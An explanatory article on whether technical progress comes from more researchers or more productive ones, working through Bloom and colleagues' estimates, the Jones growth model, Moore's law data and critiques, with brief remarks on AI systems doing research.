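# More researchers or more productive researchers? Sources of progress in chips and AI

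## How progress is divided between the number of researchers and what each one achieves

Economists often express the speed of technical progress as the number of researchers working on a technology multiplied by how much each one achieves. The technology may be as broad as the productivity of a whole economy or as narrow as a chess program. In many of the cases economists have measured, the speed of progress stayed roughly level for decades while the number of researchers rose and the achievement per researcher fell, both by large amounts.

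The split is meant to show whether progress would have continued at the same pace if the research workforce had stopped growing. The record of progress alone cannot show this, because the workforce did grow. If each researcher achieves as much as ever, a workforce of fixed size is enough to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. If each achieves less over time, steady progress has depended on hiring and will slow down when hiring does. The question also has a newer use, because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so the size of the workforce depends partly on the technology it is improving.

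### Research effort and research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of computer chips, crops, medicine and American companies, put the accounting in one line:

growth rate of the technology = research productivity × research effort

Growth here means percentage growth per year. Research effort is the amount of research input, and research productivity is growth divided by research effort. If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% a year, and decades later it takes 2,000 to get the same 2%, research productivity has halved.

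The equation is true by definition, so only the trends in its terms are informative. Whenever growth stays steady while research effort rises, research productivity falls by this definition, even if every researcher is as clever and hard-working as before.

Bloom and colleagues applied the method to the whole American economy. They measured growth as the increase in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Between the 1930s and the years after 2000, research effort rose by a factor of 23, while the growth rate fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41. At that pace it halves about every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

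Dividing progress this way is sound arithmetic, but it is much weaker evidence about what would have happened with fewer researchers. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research organization Epoch AI, tested whether measured research input had any influence on American total factor productivity and could not rule out that it had none. Two series that both drift smoothly for decades contain little information about whether one drives the other.

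### Counting people or counting money

Two common measures of research effort are headcount and total research spending divided by a researcher's wage. The second gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a laboratory's annual budget rises from $10 million to $40 million while the going wage rises from $100,000 to $200,000, its research effort by this measure doubles from 100 to 200, regardless of how many researchers it employs.

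Bloom and colleagues mostly measured research effort as spending divided by the average earnings of college-educated men. This measure includes equipment and materials, which a headcount misses, and makes some allowance for talent. If laboratories hire the best people first, later recruits earn less and so add less to measured effort.

Research spending must be divided by the wage because wages rise along with technology in a growing economy, so a fixed team costs more each year. Dividing growth by raw spending would make research productivity appear to fall even if every researcher achieved as much as before.

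The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, whom Erdil and colleagues cite, argue that the correction may still fail to capture the gap between the average researcher and the last one hired. Graduate wages may also understate how fast the price of a good researcher has risen, because the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of the graduate wage and got similar results.

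Research effort is harder to measure in AI because so much of the money goes on computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that no existing price index suits AI research spending, since the price of computing falls quickly and wages do not. Some studies of AI therefore count computing power as a separate part of research effort, while others count only people.

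### From constant to declining research productivity

The influential growth models of the early 1990s, by Paul Romer, by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, assumed that research productivity stays constant. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, simplifies them to a model in which the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. If 1,000 researchers produce 2% growth this year, the same 1,000 will produce 2% every year, and 2,000 would produce 4%.

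The assumption was attractive partly because it implied that a permanent subsidy that put more people into research would permanently raise the growth rate. But it also implies that if the population grows and a fixed share of it does research, the growth rate itself should grow exponentially. Nothing like that happened in the twentieth century. On the American figures above, the growth rate should have risen 23-fold along with research effort.

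Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who was later one of the four behind the accounting above, made this objection and offered a repair. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model so that a growing research workforce could coexist with steady growth. The version in general use today is:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, for example the number of transistors on a chip. dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. L is research effort. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) describe how research responds to crowding and to past success. A constant in front of the right-hand side would set the units, and a suitable choice of units makes it equal to one. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

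g = L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time produce twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as much, because they repeat or crowd out each other's work, as when several companies race for the same patent. Nobody has established the value of λ. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1 and checked their main results with 0.75. They reasoned that dividing by wages already allows for weaker recruits, and that duplication is probably worse when a field doubles overnight than when it doubles over 20 years. They also note that λ could exceed 1 if researchers benefit from having more colleagues.

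The other exponent, β, measures how much harder progress gets as the technology advances. If β is 0, past progress doesn't affect the growth rate a given team can produce, and setting λ to 1 as well gives the models of the early 1990s. If β is 1, the same team produces half the growth rate once the technology has doubled. A negative β means progress gets easier. "Harder" refers to percentage gains. If β is between 0 and 1, the absolute gain from a given team still rises as A rises.

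Several economists, including Alwyn Young and Pietro Peretto, did not accept this repair. They kept research productivity constant by assuming that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, so the extra researchers spread out over the extra products and the number working on each stays the same. Jones replied in the 1998 paper that this removes the problem only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. But the argument did expose a weakness in evidence about whole economies, which is a large part of why Bloom and colleagues later measured single technologies, where spreading out over new products cannot explain the trend.

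### Deriving the return to research

Suppose that technology and research effort have each been growing at a constant percentage rate for some time. Economists call this a steady path. Take the logarithm of the growth equation:

log g = λ log L − β log A

On a steady path g does not change, so the change in the right-hand side must be zero. The rate of change of log L is the growth rate of effort, and the rate of change of log A is the growth rate of the technology. That leaves:

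λ × (growth of L) = β × (growth of A)

Rearranging gives the number that most of the studies in this field try to estimate, the return to research:

r = λ/β = (growth of A) / (growth of L)

The parameter r is the number of times the technology doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the workforce eventually leads to a fourfold improvement. The gain arrives gradually, as the larger workforce advances the technology to a level where further progress is hard enough to bring growth back to its steady rate.

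*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) estimates that new ideas account for about 1 percentage point of annual US growth since 1950. Jones assumes an r of one third, so the formula implies that research effort grew by about 3% a year. Labor force growth contributed 1 point of that 3%, and a rising share of workers doing research contributed the other 2. The share cannot rise forever. Once it levels off, the contribution of ideas gradually falls toward a third of a percentage point a year, or toward zero if the labor force also stops growing. Jones presents these as back-of-the-envelope figures and says other values of r are possible.

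Dividing one growth rate by another requires almost no data, but the answer depends heavily on both rates being right.

The estimate of r, the technology's rate of improvement divided by the growth rate of researchers, depends partly on which researchers are counted. In a young field, the number of people working on the leading projects can grow far faster than the number in the wider discipline, because it starts from almost nothing. If a technology improves by 20% a year, r is 0.5 using a narrow count that grows by 40% a year, and 2 using a broad count that grows by 10%.

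The division also assumes that a technology is growing at its steady rate. After a disturbance, growth returns to that rate at a speed that depends on β. Jones (2021) considers a technology whose steady rate is 1% a year and which is currently growing at 2%. With β at 3, it takes 14 years to get halfway back, and with β at 0.2, it takes 203. A technology with a faster steady rate gets there sooner. Until growth settles, a measurement mixes the return to research with the lingering effect of the disturbance. Erdil and colleagues consider the division a decent default for quick estimates, but find that it can be off by a factor of three or more when they compare it with careful statistical methods.

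Even perfect measurements of the two growth rates give only the ratio of λ to β. An r of 2 fits a field with no duplication (λ = 1) and a β of 0.5, but it fits equally well a field with heavy duplication (λ = 0.5) where progress gets harder only half as fast (β = 0.25). The two fields look identical as long as both series grow smoothly, so an observer can distinguish them only when the growth of research effort changes. If the workforce suddenly doubles, the technology's growth rate also doubles in the field without duplication, but rises by only 41% in the other. Erdil and colleagues calculate that fitting the full equation takes at least four measurements of the technology's level, along with the effort between them, and more if the data are noisy.

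### What happens when the workforce stops growing

If a hypothetical technology improves by 10% a year while its research workforce grows by 5% a year, then r = 10/5 = 2. If there is no duplication, λ = 1 and β = 0.5.

If the workforce L stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.5), or one over the square root of the technology level A. The growth rate therefore halves each time the technology level quadruples. It starts at 10%, then falls to 5% when the technology is 4 times as good and to 2.5% when it is 16 times as good.

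So without more researchers, progress would never have stopped, but it would have slowed. The first quadrupling would have taken 20 years, compared with about 14 if hiring had gone on as before. The next would have taken 40 years, and the one after that 80. The slowdown would have been easy to miss in the first decade.

This forecast depends on the split between λ and β, which is unknown. In the field with heavy duplication, where λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but the growth rate halves only after the technology has improved 16-fold. Progress in two fields with the same history and the same r can therefore slow at quite different rates after a hiring freeze.

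### When technology supplies the researchers

So far L has been a number of people, and whatever made it grow lay outside the technology. Suppose instead that research labor itself rises in proportion to A. This might be roughly true of a program that does research, if doubling its efficiency let the same computers run twice as many copies. Three lines show what follows, with c as a constant:

1. Growth depends on effort and on the level already reached: g = L^λ × A^(−β).
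2. Research labor scales with the technology: L = c × A.
3. Putting the second line into the first: g = c^λ × A^(λ−β).

Whether growth speeds up or slows down now depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the technology improves. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero, though more slowly than it would with a frozen workforce. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

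In the invented example r is 2, so growth speeds up. When the technology quadruples, so does the amount of research labor. Each unit of labor achieves half as much as before, since β is still 0.5. Four times the labor at half the productivity gives twice the growth. The table compares this case with the other two, all starting from growth of 10% a year.

| Level of the technology | Workforce frozen | Workforce grows 5% a year | Research labor scales with the technology |
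|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the start | 5% growth, year 20 | 10% growth, year 14 | 20% growth, year 10 |
| 16 times | 2.5%, year 60 | 10%, year 28 | 40%, year 15 |
| 64 times | 1.25%, year 140 | 10%, year 42 | 80%, year 17.5 |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three columns, but this doesn't by itself mean that progress must slow down. When β is above 0, a fixed workforce produces slower and slower growth. Whether a workforce that expands with the technology can offset the increasing difficulty depends on how β compares with λ.

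Taken literally, the right-hand column reaches infinity in year 20, which no real technology will do. The equation leaves out everything else that research needs. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for something more modest, namely progress that keeps speeding up while human labor, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. They stress that it can be temporary. Their condition has separate terms for AI capability and its effect on research, so r is only one factor.

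The threshold for r also changes if a doubling of technology adds more or less than one doubling of research labor. If it adds only half a doubling, r has to exceed 2. An appendix by Erdil and colleagues describes a case with a lower threshold, in which the research input is capital. The economy builds capital out of its own output, so capital helps to produce more capital even when technology doesn't improve. If a 1% increase in capital raises output by a third of a percent, growth accelerates when r exceeds two thirds.

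Measured values of r fall on both sides of 1. With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β imply an r of about 0.3 for the American economy and about 5 for computer chips.

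## Moore's law: eighteen times as many researchers for the same rate of doubling

The r of about 5 for computer chips comes from Bloom and colleagues' analysis of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches it computes with) was doubling at regular intervals. The law is now usually stated as a doubling about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the industry kept roughly to this pace while its research effort rose 18-fold.

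### Measuring progress and effort

Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the number of transistors on a central processing unit, the chip that runs a computer's programs. On a logarithmic chart, the counts since 1971 lie close to a straight line. Doubling every two years amounts to growth of about 35% a year with continuous compounding, or 41% with annual compounding. Bloom and colleagues used the 35% figure for the whole period, so all of the trend in research productivity comes from changes in research effort. They mention talk that Moore's law is slowing down and remark that "there always seems to be such discussion". A slowdown would make the fall in research productivity larger.

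"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calls the number of transistors per chip "chip density", but this number also rises when manufacturers make bigger chips. The paper uses the transistor count rather than computing power per watt or the cost of computing because it is the original form of Moore's law.

Research effort was harder to measure. The study added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment worldwide. Some of the firms, such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung, also made many other products, so the study used patents to estimate the share of their research that went into chips. If a tenth of a conglomerate's American patents were in the semiconductor class, the study counted a tenth of its research budget. It then divided the total by graduate wages, as it did elsewhere, to calculate research effort.

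The main estimate counts all research by specialist chip firms and applies the patent shares only to conglomerates. On this basis, research effort grew by 6.8% a year. Density grew at a constant 35% a year, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

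### How much depends on whose research counts

A stricter version of the count applies the patent shares to every firm. This makes a large difference for Intel, whose semiconductor patents fell from 75% of its patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Another version gives half weight to conglomerates and to newer firms such as Micron and SK Hynix, which concentrate on memory chips or on chips for televisions and cars. Even their semiconductor patents may have little to do with Moore's law.

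The table lists these counts and one from an earlier draft of the study. The last column shows the r that each count implies, which is 35% divided by the growth of effort.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth of effort per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Main estimate, half weight for conglomerates and newer firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
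| Patent shares applied to every firm | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Patent shares for every firm, half weight as above | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Intel only, with patent shares | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Draft of January 2017 | 78-fold | 10.1% | 3.5 |

Research productivity falls steeply however research effort is measured, but r varies almost threefold across the measures. The lowest value comes from counting only Intel's research. Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4% of the chip research that year. It later grew partly by displacing older firms, so its figures exaggerate how fast the industry's research effort grew.

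The January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues had a milder form of the same problem. It left out IBM and AT&T, and it counted fixed shares of the research at Motorola (21%) and Texas Instruments (50%). Without the big older companies, the chip research of 1971 looked much smaller than it was, and Intel appeared to account for 2.7% of it. By September, Bloom and colleagues had used the patent data to include the conglomerates, which reduced the estimated rise in research effort from 78-fold to 18-fold. The version published in 2020 keeps the 18-fold figure. They acknowledge that effort appears to grow faster than it did if a study misses research in the early years and catches it later.

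The result also depends on how progress is measured. In slides from 2018, Bloom and colleagues measured it by growth in total factor productivity instead of the transistor count. By that measure, research productivity fell 11-fold with the broad count of research effort and 5-fold with the narrow one.

Allowing for duplication reduces the estimated fall in research productivity but doesn't change r. With λ at 0.75, research productivity falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, and β drops from about 0.2 to 0.15. Because r is λ divided by β, it is still about 5.

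### A steep fall and a high return

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the American economy as a whole, where it declined by about 5% a year. Yet r is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy, because chips improved so much more. In the ten years it takes for research productivity in chips to halve, the number of transistors doubles five times, so each doubling lowers research productivity by only about 13%. For the economy, the same formula implies that a single doubling of total factor productivity lowers research productivity by about 90%.

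Chip research got only slightly harder with each unit of progress, but the industry made so much progress that the difficulty grew quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept expanding their research because so many other products use chips. Demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the extra researchers worth paying for, even though each achieved less.

Crops look more like the whole economy than like chips. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, somewhat more than chip research did over a similar period, but yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by only about 1.5% a year on average. Estimates of β for seed research run from 2.5 for cotton to 7.2 for corn, which puts r between 0.4 and 0.14. Cotton is an exception to the general decline in research productivity. When research on pests and weeds is included, effort on cotton rose only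 1.7-fold in forty years, and its research productivity rose by 1.3% a year.

They did not calculate a β for medicine, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade, not a steady percentage. Research productivity has still mostly fallen. Drug companies' research effort grew by 6% a year from 1970 to 2015, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. In cancer research, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than 8 in 1985 to just over 1 in 2006. The ratio had risen in the decade before 1985, so research in a field may get easier for a while before it gets harder.

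The study also covers listed American companies, measuring progress by their sales, stock market value or employment. Most of the resulting values of r are close to 1, so chips have by far the highest r in the main results. Chips may be less unusual than this suggests, because the sample includes few other fast-improving technologies. Bloom and colleagues considered solar panels and genome sequencing but dropped them because they could not measure the research that went into them.

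### If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level

Bloom and colleagues did not estimate how far chips would have come without the extra researchers, but their numbers are enough for a rough calculation. Set λ to 1 and β to 0.2, start with density growing at 35% a year in 1971, and hold research effort at its 1971 level. The growth equation then gives:

density relative to 1971 = (1 + β × 0.35 × years)^(1/β)

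After 43 years the part in brackets is 1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 43, or 4.01. Raised to the fifth power, this is about 1,000, so density increases about 1,000-fold. If growth instead continues at 35% for 43 years, as it did while effort rose, density increases about 3.4 million-fold.

| Year | Growth rate with effort frozen | Density with effort frozen (1971 = 1) | Density at a steady 35% (1971 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
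| 1981 | 21% | 14 | 33 |
| 1991 | 15% | 80 | 1,100 |
| 2001 | 11% | 290 | 36,000 |
| 2014 | 9% | 1,000 | 3.4 million |

A 1,000-fold increase is 10 doublings, and a 3.4 million-fold increase is nearly 22. Measured in doublings, or equivalently on a log scale, the frozen industry would have made a little under half of the real industry's progress. By 2014 it would have reached roughly the density that the real industry reached in 1991, and its chips would have had only about 0.03% as many transistors as real 2014 chips.

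In the frozen case, the growth rate ends at a quarter of its 1971 level, a much milder slowdown than the 18-fold fall in research productivity. Productivity fell that far as real chips advanced to their 2014 density, but the frozen industry would still have been working on the easier problems of 1991 in 2014. A team of the 1971 size working on the real chips of 2014 would have improved them by only about 2% a year.

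The result depends on λ, which is unknown. If λ is 0.5, an r of 5 requires a β of 0.1. With research effort frozen, density then still rises about 10,000-fold, and 61% of the doublings still happen. The loss is smaller because the extra researchers were partly repeating one another's work.

How research effort is counted matters about as much. With λ back at 1, the 78-fold rise in effort in the 2017 draft implies that density would have grown about 330-fold if effort had stayed constant. The strictest use of the patent shares implies about 3,500-fold growth.

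The calculation also assumes that the industry was already on a steady path in 1971, although it was still young, and that β stayed constant over more than twenty doublings. Progress was probably less regular than the 35% figure implies. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai tries to explain why progress sped up between 1990 and 2000.

More fundamentally, the calculation assumes that company research caused the progress. Economists would normally test this by checking whether density grew faster after effort rose faster. The study doesn't include such a test because it assigns the same growth rate to every year. The argument for a causal link is therefore mostly common sense. Engineers shrank transistors deliberately, and many research programs explicitly aimed to double density. This reasoning can't establish whether the right β is 0.1 or 0.3.

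### What the effort measure leaves out

Chip companies relied on other industries for much of their progress. Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* lists materials, optical systems, ultraclean manufacturing, factory automation, and the design and simulation of circuits among the fields that contributed. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, describes how Intel depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his closest associates promoted the law to the rest of the industry partly for this reason. In Pillai's model, a microprocessor company makes progress by repeatedly adopting better equipment from its suppliers, and its main decision is when to adopt it.

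The 11 equipment makers in the study cover part of this outside research. Their research seems to have grown faster than that of the chip companies. In the 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues, adding equipment makers to a broad list of chip firms raised the growth of effort from 44-fold to 89-fold. If research by the suppliers missing from the list grew as quickly, the true rise in effort was larger than the study's figure and r was lower. SEMI (2026), the suppliers' trade association, put worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment at $135.1 billion in 2025.

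The study also leaves out most publicly funded research because it counts company budgets. Nathan Associates' *Sparking Innovation* (2020), a report for the American chip industry's trade association, treats federal funding as a separate input. It first estimates how federal research affects private research, and then how private research affects Moore's law.

Design software and faster computers are harder to classify as either more research effort or higher productivity. In the early 1970s engineers drew much of a chip's layout by hand. By 2014 software arranged billions of transistors and simulated the result before anyone made the chip. When a chip company buys such tools from its research budget, measured effort rises by what they cost, regardless of how much they can do. A workstation that costs a tenth of a graduate's annual pay adds a tenth of a researcher whether it dates from 1985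 or 2014, even though the later machine is vastly faster. The extra speed counts as higher research productivity instead. The measured 18-fold fall in productivity is therefore smaller than it would have been without better tools, which offset some of the growing difficulty.

Bloom and colleagues make a similar point about ideas from other fields, such as materials science. These ideas raise measured research productivity, so they could explain its decline only if they contributed more at the start of the period than at the end. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that they did.

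Outside help changes both r and the outcome of a research freeze. Suppose it raised the annual growth of the effort behind Moore's law by 3.2 percentage points, to 10%. Then r would be 3.5 instead of 5. If the chip companies had frozen their own research while outside help kept growing, density would have risen about 3,400-fold by 2014 instead of 1,000-fold.

Computers are a special case because they run on chips. If design tools improve only as fast as chips do, the estimate of β already includes their contribution, because β measures how research productivity changes as density rises, whatever the cause. The calculation therefore allows for the slower chips, and so slower design computers, that a frozen industry would have had.

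### Spending and density since 2014

Research spending has grown quickly since the study's data end. *The McClean Report*, an annual review of the chip industry, put worldwide research spending at $68.4 billion in 2020 and forecast $89.3 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record* (2021). TechInsights' *Americas' Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024) gives Intel's research budget for 2023 as $16.0 billion, or 16% of the industry's. That puts the industry's total for 2023 at about $100 billion, already above the forecast for 2025.

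This is spending growth of about 13% a year over three years. Some of the increase went on higher pay. If graduate wages rose by 5% a year, research effort grew by about 8% a year, a little faster than between 1971 and 2014.

In 2024 the 20 largest chip companies spent nearly $99 billion on research, 17% more than the year before, according to a TechInsights ranking reported by TechSpot. More than a quarter of the increase came from Nvidia, which designs processors for AI and pays other companies to manufacture them. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips, raised its research spending by only 8.8%, to $6.36 billion. Much of the new money has probably gone into chip design and software, including AI tools for design, rather than into fitting more transistors onto a chip. The study used patents to separate these two kinds of research, and anyone extending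 it to the present would face the same problem.

Demand still seems to be driving research spending. According to the industry's trade association, SIA (2025), American chip companies spend more than 15% of their sales on research, so their research budgets tend to grow with sales. Worldwide chip sales reached a record $795.6 billion in 2025 (LaRocca, 2026, *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*).

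Whether transistor counts have kept up depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's largest graphics processor of 2015 had 8 billion transistors and its Blackwell processor of 2024 had 208 billion, a doubling slightly more often than every two years. But Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon in one package. Each piece has 104 billion transistors, which works out to a doubling every 2.4 years, or continuously compounded growth of about 28% a year. Each is also larger than the 2015 chip, so the number of transistors per square millimeter grew even more slowly.

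With effort growing by 8% a year, density growth of 28% a year would give an r of 3.5. This estimate is loose because it compares nine years of density growth in one company's graphics processors with three years of growth in the whole industry's spending.

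## Challenges to the chip result: are ideas harder to find, or is something else going on?

Most critics of the chip study accept that research effort rose many times over while transistor counts kept doubling at the same pace, but they dispute the conclusion that ideas became harder to find. Some object to measuring progress in percentages. Others argue that the added researchers were less able, or that companies find ideas as easily as ever but the economy has become worse at using them.

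Some of these objections would change the value of r, the return to research, while others affect only how to interpret it. If the chip result is due to something about human researchers, it may not apply to AI systems that do research.

### Percentage growth and transistors added

Responding to a draft that put the rise in research effort at 25-fold, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) questioned in *Must-Read* why exponential growth should count as normal. By DeLong's count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add about 32 million times as much density as the first. DeLong did not find it surprising that this larger increase took 25 times as many researchers.

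The study's later figures make the same point. The table measures transistors in multiples of the number on a 1971 chip.

| | 1971 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1 | 18 | up 18-fold |
| Transistors per chip | 1 | 3.4 million | up 3.4 million-fold |
| Growth per year | 35% | 35% | none |
| Percentage growth per unit of effort | 35% | 1.9% | down 18-fold |
| Transistors added per year, per unit of effort | 0.35 | 67,000 | up 190,000-fold |

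With no duplication, the growth equation predicts both trends for any β between 0 and 1, and chips have a β of about 0.2.

Bloom and colleagues use percentages because the growth models they are testing, from the early 1990s, made a prediction about percentages. Their abstract says that ideas, "and in particular the exponential growth they imply", are getting harder to find. According to the blog Nintil, they concede that the title could have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

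The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Nintil quotes, thinks economists should have expected exponentially growing inputs to produce constant progress. Nintil's author is less sure. Physicists now build far more complicated machines than Marie Curie did, but they also have computers and better materials. The author has no good explanation for why the difficulty of research should grow faster than the power of its tools.

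DeLong's objection doesn't change r, but r does depend on the unit of progress. Suppose all the progress had come from shrinking transistors in both length and width. Measuring progress by how narrow they were would give growth of 17.5% a year instead of 35%, and r would be about 2.6 instead of 5.1. Research productivity would still fall by 6.8% a year. A forecast of what happens when a technology supplies its own research labor therefore has to measure progress in a unit that tracks how much labor the technology supplies.

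### Whether the added researchers were less able

A country that multiplies its research workforce may have to hire less able people. The average researcher would then achieve less even if ideas were as easy to find as before. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

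They inferred ability from pay. In their model, workers of differing ability decide whether to go to college, and graduates then choose between research and other work. Between 1960 and 2017, the share of American workers with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%, and the share doing research rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Pay among graduates also became more unequal, as one would expect if colleges were taking in people from further down the ability range. The estimated fall in ability depends mostly on how much this inequality grew.

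Ekerdt and Wu also used surveys that followed graduates between 2010 and 2015. People who left research had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed. People who moved into research from other graduate jobs had been earning about 20% more than the colleagues they left. This suggests that someone on the borderline between research and other work is less able than the typical researcher but more able than the typical graduate elsewhere. Sorting between research and other graduate jobs had little effect on the trend, because research employed a shrinking share of graduates. Nearly all of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college.

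The weakest step is the assumption that the whole increase in pay inequality among graduates reflects ability. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge this, and argue that the error could go in either direction. Their model also holds the range of ability in the population fixed, so it leaves out any improvement from better schooling. It implies that graduates' pay advantage would be about 32% higher if their average ability had not fallen, which is close to Carneiro and Lee's earlier estimate of about 30%.

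In a supplement to the published version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) put the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021 and add evidence that doesn't depend on pay. Young Americans took the same aptitude test in two long-running surveys, one begun in 1979 and the other in 1997. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more spread-out scores in the later survey, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also collected about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent.

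Ekerdt and Wu themselves mention another possible explanation for the patent evidence. New inventors may do worse because they have more to learn before they can contribute. In that case, ideas really have become harder to find, and this has caused the decline in newcomers' records.

#### Why dividing by wages does not solve the problem

Bloom and colleagues allowed for weaker recruits by dividing research spending by a wage, which works only if that wage tracks the price of ability. Suppose a laboratory first employs 100 people at $100,000 each, and later employs 200 people who are on average three quarters as able and earn $75,000 each. Its spending has risen from $10 million to $15 million, and it has bought 1.5 times as much ability. But if graduates everywhere have become less able and the average wage has also dropped to $75,000, dividing by that wage makes effort appear to double.

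Ekerdt and Wu show this algebraically. The right divisor is the price of a fixed amount of ability, and calculating that from average pay requires already knowing average ability. Bloom and colleagues' check uses GDP per person instead of the graduate wage, but GDP per person isn't the price of research ability either.

Correcting for ability raises r. Ekerdt and Wu take 1.5% a year as a representative growth rate for total factor productivity and find that the number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year, which gives an r of 1.5/2.6, or 0.58, for the American economy. A 49% fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, so research effort adjusted for ability grew by only 1.4% a year, and r rises to 1.08. This is thin evidence that the economy lies above the threshold of 1, because r would be below 1 if productivity had grown by 1.2% a year instead of 1.5%.

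They did not study chips separately. If the same correction of 1.2% a year applied to chip research, effort would have grown by 5.6% a year instead of 6.8%. Research productivity would have fallen 11-fold instead of 18-fold, and r would be about 6.3. This correction works through the national graduate wage, so it could apply even if chip companies kept hiring the best people available. Selection could explain part of the decline in chip research productivity, but a large decline would remain.

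#### What selection implies for AI labor

Weaker recruitment and duplication both reduce what an extra researcher adds, but their long-run effects differ. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, average ability falls only while researchers make up a growing share of the workforce. Duplication gets worse whenever the number of researchers rises, even if their share stays the same. Pay data can help separate the two, because weaker recruitment widens the spread of researchers' earnings and duplication doesn't.

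The difference matters for AI systems because a laboratory can run more copies of the same model without settling for less able ones, so the loss from selection disappears. Past figures based on headcounts would then understate how much progress the extra labor could produce, and the ability-adjusted r would be the better guide. Duplication could remain, and might be worse among identical copies that tend to try the same things.

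### Whether the economy has become worse at using ideas

*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, argues that research is as productive as ever but markets have stopped rewarding its results. Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by their effects, such as higher crop yields. But however good the research is, yields will stagnate if farmers don't plant the new seeds because they haven't heard of them or think them too risky.

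The essay's main evidence comes from an earlier version of a study of American companies and their patents. In that version, the average company's ratio of patents to research spending rose by about 50% after 1977, though the data were too variable to establish a real increase. Breakthrough patents per research dollar tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it.

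Asterisk combines this with research on competition. A country's productivity depends on how productive its best companies are and how large they are. If one company produces $100 an hour per worker, another produces $200, and each employs half the workers, the average is $150. If the better company grows to employ three quarters of the workers, the average rises to $175 without any new idea. The essay cites Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity inside American companies kept growing at its old rate while less productive companies gained market share. Akcigit and Ates attribute most of the loss of dynamism to lagging companies failing to catch up with the leaders. The essay offers several possible reasons, including market power and regulation, but doesn't choose between them.

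#### What the patent data show

The newer version of the patent study gives this account less support. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked patents to census records of all private American companies with employees from 1977 to 2021. They tested four meanings of "harder to find":

- Patents per dollar of research: these rose between 1977 and 2017, after adjustment for inflation. They fell among listed companies, which may be why older studies found a decline.
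- The response to extra spending: a company that doubled its research budget got about 20% more patents at the start of the period and 39% more at the end.
- Patenting after allowing for research spending: only two of 18 versions of the analysis showed a significant long-run decline.
- The link between a company's patents and its growth in sales per worker: this stayed fairly steady and was strongest in the latest years.

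The last result is hard to reconcile with the essay in Asterisk, because the link should have weakened if companies had become worse at turning inventions into growth. Fort and colleagues find that the weakness is in the growth that a company's own patents do not predict, especially after 2002. They suggest that companies may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, although changes in regulation or competition could also be responsible.

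Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are an imperfect count of ideas. The kinds of companies that file them have also changed. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, by which time companies in information, management and professional services accounted for 66%. Some of the rise in breakthroughs per dollar may therefore reflect growth in fields such as software, where companies may patent differently.

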